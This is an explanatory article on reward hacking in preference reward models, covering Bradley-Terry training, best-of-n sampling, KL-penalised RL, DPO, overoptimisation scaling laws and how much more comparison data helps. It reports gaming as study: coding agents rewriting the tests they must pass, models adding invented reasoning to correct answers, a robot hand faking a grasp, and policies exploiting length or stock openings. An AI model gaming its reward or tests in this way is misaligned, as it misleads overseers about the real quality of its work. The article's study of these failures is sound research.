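# Reward hacking in preference-based reward models, and data curation as a defence

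## How a preference reward model is trained and used

A preference reward model is a machine-learning model that gives numerical scores to a language model's responses. It is trained on comparisons in which a person or another AI system reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers then use the score in place of human judgement, either to pick the best of several responses or to train the language model to write responses that score higher. The training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Because the score is only an estimate of quality, optimising heavily for it can produce responses that score well but are no better than before, or are worse. Researchers call this reward hacking. One defence is data curation, which means choosing, checking, correcting and adding to the comparisons from which the reward model learns.

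The method began with simulated robots and Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents for both on people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. One robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour to collect. There was also an early exploit in Pong, where an agent trained only on comparisons from the start of training sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless volleys. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the method to text in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, using about 65,000 comparisons between summaries. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had only imitated human examples. In *Training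 language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method to general requests. Their labellers preferred the output of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to that of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks one response as preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the statistics involved, gives an example from a public dataset. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One response, from an older model, reads "Jacob Zuma". The other, from GPT-4, names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change and suggests checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the GPT-4 response, which is more accurate, more careful and much longer, but the label does not record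 which of these qualities led to the choice.

Developers collect comparisons because an annotator who could not write an ideal answer can often tell which of two answers is better. Christiano and colleagues also found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent numerical scores.

Getting from labels to scores takes an assumption about how the labels arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of an annotator picking response A over response B depends only on the difference between their scores:

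P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. Scores of 2 and 1 give σ(1), or 73%, and a gap of three points gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. They then adjust the parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair in which the annotator preferred A, training reduces the quantity

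loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

With scores of 2 for A and 1 for B, the loss is 0.31. Had the annotator preferred B, it would be 1.31.

One training step on this pair pushes r(A) up and r(B) down. The strength of the push is one minus the probability the model gave the observed label, which here is 0.27. If the two scores were swapped, it would be 0.73. If the model already scored the preferred response five points higher, there would be almost no push. Mislabelled pairs matter more for data quality, because when the model correctly scores the better response far above the other, a wrong label pushes the scores in the wrong direction with nearly full strength.

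The step also changes the scores of other responses. Liu and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of features that the language model extracts from the prompt and response. The step moves the weights along the difference between A's features and B's, so any feature that A has more of gains weight, whether or not it influenced the annotator. In the South African example, both accuracy and length gain weight.

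The labels are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, since people sometimes err even when the gap in quality is large. They also let people mark two clips as equally good. For a tie, the loss gives each ordering half the weight and is lowest when the two scores are equal.

Preference pairs are often not independent, because many can come from a single ranking. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank four to nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled these pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process all the pairs from a prompt together.

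### What comparisons leave open

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a given prompt turns scores of 2 and 1 into 102 and 101, but the predicted probability that the first response is preferred stays at 73%. This constant can differ between prompts, so a score of 2 on one prompt and 1 on another is no evidence that the first response is better. Developers set the zero point by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The constant is harmless when one model compares responses to the same prompt, but it causes trouble when developers combine several reward models. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that a median or minimum across models means little if each has its own constant.

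A deeper ambiguity is what the score responds to. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that several reward functions can fit the same comparisons equally well, even with infinite data, but noted that this is harmless if they all lead to the same behaviour. For single responses under the Bradley-Terry model, only the per-prompt constant would be left undetermined if annotators compared every possible response with every other, but no real dataset comes close to this. *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that learned scores can be meaningfully compared only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. If the accurate answer is also the longer one in every training pair, a reward for accuracy and a reward for length fit the data equally well.

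Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models on the same summarisation comparisons, varying only the random seeds, with five for pretraining and five for the later training on preferences. The models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs. At the middle of three model sizes, accuracy averaged 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.7 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they disagreed more than half the time. Accuracy on ordinary pairs was therefore a poor guide to which response a model would rank highest, and the reward score is used to favour the highest-ranked responses.

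### Three ways to use the score

The policy is the language model whose output developers want to improve. The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring response. Because only the order of the scores matters, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that a reward model used this way needs to rank responses correctly but does not need to get the probabilities right.

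Selection still changes the distribution of responses that users receive. The standard measure of this change is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over responses from the new distribution, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. It is zero when nothing has changed. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence for best-of-n is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. This formula is only an upper bound, although earlier work had treated it as exact. For example, if the original policy has only two equally likely responses, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69, however large n is. They also showed that the selected response beats a fresh sample from the original policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time,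 judged by the same score. With n = 16, each of the 17 responses (the 16 candidates and the fresh sample) has an equal chance of scoring highest, so the limit is 16/17, or 94%.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, as a standard component of training. This method compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, so a constant added to every score for that prompt cancels out.

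Left alone, such training would chase the score wherever it led. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting point, and the objective becomes:

maximise: average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy in training, π_ref a frozen copy of the starting policy, and β the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues included the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and to keep its output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

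The objective has an exact solution:

π(y given x) ∝ π_ref(y given x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Under the best policy, the probability of each response is its starting probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If two responses start out equally likely and score 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one becomes about 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1.

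The same arithmetic shows how a weak penalty can let a single scoring error dominate the policy. Suppose the starting policy gives a certain bad response once in a million times, and the reward model wrongly scores it two points above every alternative. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the bad response about seven times in a million. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy gives it 99.8% of the time. Real training only approximates the optimum and may never sample so rare a response, but the objective favours that shift. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from its starting point but, as Eisenstein and colleagues stress, does not correct errors in the score. It also limits improvement where the score is right.

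Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does without a separate reward model. They turned the exact solution around to express the reward in terms of the policy:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y given x) / π_ref(y given x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is the rescaling factor. It is far too expensive to compute, because it sums over every possible response, but it depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two responses to one prompt, it cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

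loss = −log σ( β log [π(A) / π_ref(A)] − β log [π(B) / π_ref(B)] )

Each training step makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, with the largest updates on pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. The reward is still implicit in how far the policy has raised or lowered the probability of each response, and it inherits the flaws of the same comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that methods of this family also suffer from overoptimisation.

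### Reward hacking and ordinary error

Every reward model makes mistakes. In a test with Ouyang and colleagues' data, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they were trained on 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time. Much of the error reflects disagreement among people. Ordering a pair wrongly has no further effect if nobody acts on the score.

A reward model's score is called the proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to measure is called the gold reward. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without improving the response, or while making it worse. It requires both errors in the reward model and optimisation against its score. Overoptimisation occurs when the gold reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising. Human judgements of quality are expensive, so experiments often use a trusted substitute. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model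 Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a large reward model in place of human judges.

An example from Baldo and colleagues shows the difference between an error and a hack. They trained a policy to write a counsellor's replies, using a reward model built on psychologists' preferences. The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. One such opening is harmless, and a reward model that slightly overrates it has made a trivial mistake, but optimisation exploited that mistake until the policy used the opening in most of its replies.

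*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a stricter formal definition, in which a proxy is hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true one. Its example is a cleaning robot in a house with three equally important rooms. A proxy that rewards the robot for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, but not the kitchen, is not hackable. A proxy that rewards it for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together, while the true reward ranks them the opposite way. The paper also proves that when policies may choose actions at random with any probabilities, every proxy is hackable unless it or the true reward is constant, or the two rank all policies identically. This result leaves open whether training would ever arrive at a harmful change of policy.

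*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimisation that produces a policy with lower true reward than the policy it started from. This excludes a policy that improves a great deal and then loses half of the gain. A broader definition that counts this loss is more useful for judging data curation, because better comparisons might have prevented it.

### Checkable rewards and open-ended tasks

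For mathematics and code, developers have largely moved to verifiable rewards, where a program checks the final answer or runs unit tests. Baldo and colleagues describe these as the standard in 2026 and note that models can be optimised against them for much longer than against preference models. Models can cheat on them too: the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that rewrite the tests they are supposed to pass, and models that attach invented reasoning to a correct final answer.

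The survey treats all of this as one phenomenon, the exploitation of an imperfect proxy. That is fair as a definition, but the fixes differ. A unit test applies a rule that somebody wrote. If an agent gets around the rule by editing the test, the developer can lock the file or write stricter tests. A preference reward model learns its rule from comparisons during training, so changing the comparisons can change the rule.

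Preference models are still used because no program can verify the quality of a counselling reply or a short story. The main alternative is a rubric, a written list of criteria against which another language model judges each response. A rubric covers only what its writers thought to include, and even experts may apply it inconsistently. Baldo and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists agreed poorly when rating language-model responses with a shared rubric. They argue that a preference model can capture qualities that people recognise but cannot easily list. They also concede that avoiding exploits is hard, perhaps impossible, when training on reward models alone.

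## What happens as optimisation against the model increases

Suppose a reward model scores some responses too high and others too low, but is right on average. The score of a randomly chosen response is then a fair guide to its quality, but the highest score out of a hundred is probably an overestimate, because most top scores are due partly to quality and partly to error in the response's favour. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has typically overestimated the item's value. Drawing more candidates raises the top score, but it also raises the chance that this score is a large overestimate.

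This alone does not make responses worse. Gao and colleagues work out a simple case in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent random noise, and both follow a bell curve. For a response with a given proxy reward,

expected gold = average gold + (proxy − average proxy) × V / (V + N)

where V is the variance of the gold reward across responses and N is the variance of the noise. If V and N are equal, a response that scores two points above average is really only one point better than average. Half the apparent gain is illusory, but the other half is real, and a higher proxy reward still means a higher gold reward on average. Noise of this kind makes optimisation disappointing without making it harmful.

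Quality falls only if the errors are concentrated among the responses that optimisation favours. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) illustrates this with a proxy that is wrong by the same amount on every response. This proxy still ranks responses perfectly, so best-of-n sampling with it never causes a systematic decline. Khalaf and colleagues list four ways the true reward can change as n grows: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Wang and colleagues describe the rise and fall as inevitable for a broad class of sampling methods, which is more than that list supports. Khalaf and colleagues also argue that the curve of true reward against n changes direction at most once. That holds if true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises, but if quality goes up and down repeatedly, the curve can have several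 peaks.

### A worked example with three responses

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example small enough to compute by hand. A policy has three possible responses to a prompt. Each response has a true acceptability (the probability that the user finds it acceptable) and a score on some spurious feature. The proxy reward is 60% acceptability and 40% the spurious feature score.

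| Response | Starting probability | True acceptability | Spurious score | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Hack | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

This proxy looks sound on ordinary samples. Its correlation with true acceptability is 0.88 across the starting policy's responses. When the policy produces two different responses, the proxy ranks them correctly 92% of the time and errs only when one of them is the hack. *Correlated Proxies* defines a realistic proxy by this kind of positive correlation, measured on the starting policy's behaviour.

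A developer now optimises the policy against the proxy with a KL penalty. As the previous section explained, the best policy is the starting policy with each probability multiplied by exp(proxy reward / λ) and then rescaled. Gans writes λ for the penalty strength that the previous section called β. A smaller λ means harder optimisation.

| λ | Good | Mediocre | Hack | Average proxy reward | Average true acceptability |
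|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.619 | 0.862 |
| 0.01 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 |

Optimisation works as intended at first. The mediocre response scores 0.14 below the good one, so it loses most of its probability early. The hack scores only 0.02 above the good response. That advantage multiplies the hack's odds relative to the good response by 1.2 at λ = 0.1, which hardly matters because the hack is so rare, but by 55 at λ = 0.005. True acceptability peaks near λ = 0.035 and drops below its starting level once λ is under about 0.008. Throughout the decline, the average proxy reward keeps rising slowly, so a developer who watched only the proxy would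 see steady progress.

Best-of-n sampling on the same three responses shows the same pattern. Average acceptability peaks at 0.84 when n = 4. By n = 19 it is below its starting level, and from n = 35 the hack is selected more than half the time. The hack has the highest score, so it is selected whenever it appears among the candidates.

The usual explanation of reward hacking is a general version of this, called distribution shift. A reward model learns from comparisons between an earlier policy's responses, and it is reasonably accurate on similar responses. Optimisation then shifts the policy towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of response that hardly appeared in the comparisons, where nothing in training corrected the reward model's scores. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model learns that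 longer is better without limit, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after this stops helping. The counselling policy's growing habit of opening with "Okay" was a similar drift away from its original responses.

Reward hacking can occur even when the proxy is wrong about only a small share of responses. In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and built a proxy that agreed with the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where a higher proxy score meant lower quality. When the disagreement was confined to the top 5%, plain best-of-n had fallen well behind a more cautious selection rule by about n = 50. This is because, with 50 candidates, there is a 92% chance that at least one comes from the top 5%, and best-of-n then selects from that group.

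### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues ran the experiment that later work builds on. Their gold model, which stood in for human judges, was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They set aside 10% of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold model's score. The main reinforcement-learning runs had no KL penalty. A later section discusses whether such a penalty protects against reward hacking.

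In both cases the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept rising. Two formulas fit the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R(d) is the average gold reward after optimisation, on a scale where the starting policy averages zero and gold scores have a variance of one. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, chosen because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. The logarithm is natural. The constants α and β come from fitting the curve and differ between the two methods and between reward models. This β is unrelated to the strength of a KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the decline offsets that improvement.

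Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a gold reward of α²/(4β). The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gold reward of β e^(α/β − 1). The gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The researchers acknowledge that the reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They tried alternatives without this problem, but those fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed an extra constant.

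Gao and colleagues placed best-of-n on this scale using the KL formula from the previous section, log n − (n − 1)/n. It gives 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000, so d is 1.35 and 2.43 respectively. Using more than sixty times as many samples therefore moves the policy less than twice as far. With made-up constants of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward would be 0.90 at n = 16, peak at 1.00 near n = 147, and fall to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000. The curve is flat near the peak, so a developer could use many more samples than the optimum and lose little gold reward.

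The KL formula gives only an upper bound, as Beirami and colleagues showed, so the best-of-n distances are upper limits too. In the three-response example with n = 16, the formula gives 1.84, while the true divergence is about 1.0. The gap should be much smaller for long text, where the policy rarely writes the same response twice.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They found no comparably good formula for the proxy reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats their result as the empirical law, in which gold reward at first grows like the square root of the KL divergence, then falls beyond some threshold. It adds that the threshold must depend on how many comparisons the proxy was trained on (see the next section).

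The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much messier. One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy selecting the answer. At n = 10, it selected "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, it selected an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, it selected an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55.

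### How model size moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models were more robust to optimisation. With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, the constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, roughly in line with its logarithm. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. A lower β moves the peak to a larger d and a higher gold reward, and the exponential in the formula makes the effect large. If α is 1, cutting β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises the gold reward there from 1.36 to 1.79. These constants are again only for illustration, but they show how a modestly more robust reward model could allow much more optimisation before the gold reward peaks.

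Gao and colleagues think α is lower than the slope of the proxy reward because noise dilutes the gain, and they attribute β mostly to distribution shift. This reasoning is sensible, since simple noise cannot produce a decline, but they did not test it separately. A direct test would measure the reward model's accuracy on the optimised policy's responses at each stage.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimisation in these experiments. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was almost the same. The researchers had expected a more capable policy to find the proxy's flaws sooner. However, they compared only two sizes and warn that their laws may break down for models capable of deliberately manipulating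 the reward model.

KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimisation methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward also declined by the same amount only at a higher divergence. Some changes to a policy add divergence without affecting gold or proxy reward, while others change behaviour a great deal but add little divergence. The two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak. Developers therefore can't rely on a divergence that is safe for one method being safe for another.

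### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model to exploit, yet *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports the same pattern. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using DPO and two relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same quantity. They tested seven strengths of the constraint and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

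Win rates again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Under loose constraints, the largest models did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The 1-billion-parameter model began to get worse almost immediately. IPO declined the least of the three methods, and at 6.9 billion parameters it showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore support win rates rising and then falling with distance, but do not show which formula describes that pattern.

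To test whether the models were simply learning to write longer summaries, the researchers also trained the 2.8-billion-parameter model with a correction that discourages length. Its performance still rose and then declined, and the correction may even have made the decline worse. At small divergences, the corrected model did worse than the standard one. The models clearly exploited length, especially the smaller ones, whose implicit rewards followed length more closely, but correcting for this one known spurious feature did not change the overall pattern.

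This training never scores newly written responses, so the researchers offer a slightly different explanation, which is that the loss leaves much of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three equally likely responses, and the data contain two contradictory labels, one preferring A to B and one preferring B to A. The loss is lowest when A and B remain equally likely, regardless of how likely they are. A policy that gives A and B 50% each therefore fits the data as well as one that gives them 0.5% each and puts the other 99% on response C, which no annotator ever saw. In a small simulation with a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences absent from the data. Distribution shift still plays a part, but here the policy's behaviour on unseen responses and the implicit reward's errors on them are the same thing.

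### How well a synthetic judge stands in for people

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model defined what counted as good, so its labels were correct by definition. They were also perfectly consistent, yet the proxies still failed under heavy optimisation. Overoptimisation can therefore arise from training an imperfect model on a limited number of comparisons, even without careless or dishonest annotators.

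The design leaves out any gap between what the labels reward and what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. A proxy that copied those labels perfectly would still reward the trick. They also note that reward models may have correlated errors. The gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family, and if they share a mistake, exploiting it raises both scores and counts as an improvement. This seems to have happened with the riddle, where the gold model scored the pothole answer above "A sponge" and few people would agree. The measured declines may well understate the real ones as a result.

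Stiennon and colleagues found the same general pattern in human judgements. They optimised summarisation policies to different degrees against an early version of their reward model and had labellers compare the output with reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. Quality peaked sooner and at a lower level when they selected summaries for ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference text.

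Human and simulated judges can disagree about where performance peaks. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator that replaces human annotators with language models, compared three sources of labels, using each both to train policies and to evaluate them. Win rates rose and then fell with human labels, and also with labels from a pool of 13 simulated annotators with random errors added. With a single GPT-4 annotator, which was more consistent than people are, they did not decline. That annotator also rated best-of-1,024 much higher than PPO, whereas human evaluators preferred PPO, with win rates of 55% for PPO and 51% for best-of-1,024.

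That seems to conflict with the results of Gao and colleagues, who did find a decline with an equally consistent gold model. One plausible reason is that *AlpacaFarm*'s models all started from a 7-billion-parameter base, larger than any of Gao and colleagues' proxies, so the peak may have been beyond the range tested. Either way, where the peak falls with a synthetic judge is a poor guide to how far a developer can safely optimise against a reward model trained on human labels.

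## How much more data or cleaner labels can help

The most obvious ways to improve a flawed reward model are to collect more comparisons and to label them more accurately. Gao and colleagues tested the first by varying the number of comparisons while keeping the reward model at 12 million parameters. More data raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimisation. The constants α and β had changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but they followed no comparably clean pattern as the dataset grew, so the experiment gave no formula for how much extra data helps.

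The reward models needed at least about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, models of every size did hardly better than chance, and optimising against them gained little. Above that number they all improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. To check whether small datasets failed only because they allowed too few training steps, the researchers compared four passes over 2,000 comparisons with one pass over 8,000, which takes the same number of steps. The extra passes left the gold reward unchanged, while 8,000 different comparisons raised it substantially. The loss on held-out pairs, which is 0.693 for a model that guesses, was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 comparisons, 0.684 after four passes, and 0.655 after one pass over 8,000.

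### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias propose the missing formula in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their model treats optimisation as picking from a long list of possible responses. Each response has a gold reward drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation s, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. The developer receives M comparisons, on pairs chosen without any knowledge of the rewards or of the prompt to come. The developer then builds a policy whose KL divergence from the starting policy is at most K. The starting policy ignores the rewards, so its responses are average. However the developer uses the comparisons, the expected improvement on that average obeys

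gain ≤ s × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof has two halves, one for each quantity inside the brackets.

Moving a bell curve up by t standard deviations produces a KL divergence of t²/2, and no other change with the same divergence raises the average more. If the divergence is limited to K, the average can therefore rise by at most √(2K) standard deviations, which is two for K = 2 and four for K = 8. Formally, a standard inequality limits the gain to K/λ + λs²/2 for every positive number λ, where s is the standard deviation, and the smallest value of this bound is s√(2K).

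The second half concerns M. The comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. In this model the developer learns nothing from them about any other response, and so can only expect the others to be average. Even if the labels gave exact gold rewards, the developer could do no better than pick the best of those 2pM or so responses. The best of many draws from a bell curve improves slowly with the number of draws. The best of 100 is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 is 3.9 above it. For m draws the average is at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula allows for falling back on an average response.

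Both limits always apply, so the smaller one is the ceiling on the gain. The researchers also prove that a developer can come close to it. One way is to take about √(2M) responses and compare each with every other, which ranks them all using at most M comparisons. Picking the highest-ranked relevant response then achieves a gain of nearly s√(2 log(p√(2M))) when the dataset is large and K is not the limit. The square root inside the logarithm halves it, so this gain is at least about 71% of the ceiling. The achievable gain therefore grows as the square root of whichever is smaller, K or log M.

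Random labelling errors do not change this growth rate. The ceiling stays the same because its proof already allowed for perfect knowledge of the compared responses. The construction still works if the developer ranks responses by the share of comparisons they win, since errors average out over each response's many comparisons. Noise only increases the number of comparisons needed before the gain approaches its limit.

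√(log M) grows very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, multiplies it by about 1.4, from 2.53 to 3.55. Another 500-fold increase, to 150 million, multiplies it by only 1.2. At 300,000 comparisons, doubling the dataset increases it by less than 3%.

### Testing the law

The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, which labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Each prompt had 300 pairs, and they grew the dataset from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-n sampling reached at any n.

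For the smallest proxy, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. The √(log M) curve explained 98.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter proxy and 97.2% for the largest. Replacing best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled responses that approximates the exact solution of KL-penalised training gave nearly the same results. The fitted curves include a constant a, so the measured gain need not have grown by the factor of 1.4 calculated above.

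The evidence for slow, roughly logarithmic growth is strong, but the evidence for the square root is weaker because √(log M) and log M are almost linear functions of each other over this range. For the smallest proxy, a curve in plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation and the square-root curve explained 99.2%, a difference that is not statistically significant. With clean labels, however, the tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies.

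In a separate run on the two smaller proxies, the researchers added noise by drawing each label at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. The square-root curve still explained 95% to 96% of the variation, though plain log M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy. The noise was milder than the percentage suggests, because Bradley-Terry errors fall mostly on pairs with close gold rewards, where a wrong label does the least damage. The fits describe only the shape of the curve, not how much the noise lowered the gold reward.

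In this experiment, training on more comparisons also meant using more prompts and more parameter updates, from two prompts and one update with 600 comparisons to 1,000 prompts and 500 updates with 300,000. Gao and colleagues' test with repeated passes suggests that the extra updates alone would not have helped much, but neither experiment separates the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied prompts. The theory is also a simplification, because real reward models generalise to responses that nobody compared, and the gold scores were visibly skewed for the four prompts that the researchers examined. Given these differences, the curve fits surprisingly well.

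The researchers advise increasing the divergence budget K in line with log(pM), where M is the number of comparisons. A smaller budget misses possible gains, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n − 1, so ten times as many comparisons justify about ten times as many candidates. Because p is unknown, this rule shows how fast the budget should grow but not how large it should be. With 300,000 comparisons, for example, log(pM) is 12.6 if p is 100% and 8.0 if it is 1%. Developers also need separate budgets for best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which use divergence very differently.

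The theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. In the researchers' construction, the proxy reward of each response equals its expected gold reward given the comparisons, so optimising beyond the limit wastes effort but does no harm. The researchers also used no human labels and trained no policies in their experiments, and the labels they did use had no systematic bias relative to the gold model used to evaluate the results.

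### Millions of human votes

Results from much larger sets of human preference data are less clear-cut. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, treating the answer with more net votes as preferred. Some of the test pairs included a response with an inserted factual error, or one that was well written but off-topic or incomplete. For every model size, the loss on these pairs fell as a power law in the amount of training data. This is encouraging, because a policy can exploit a reward model that overlooks such flaws.

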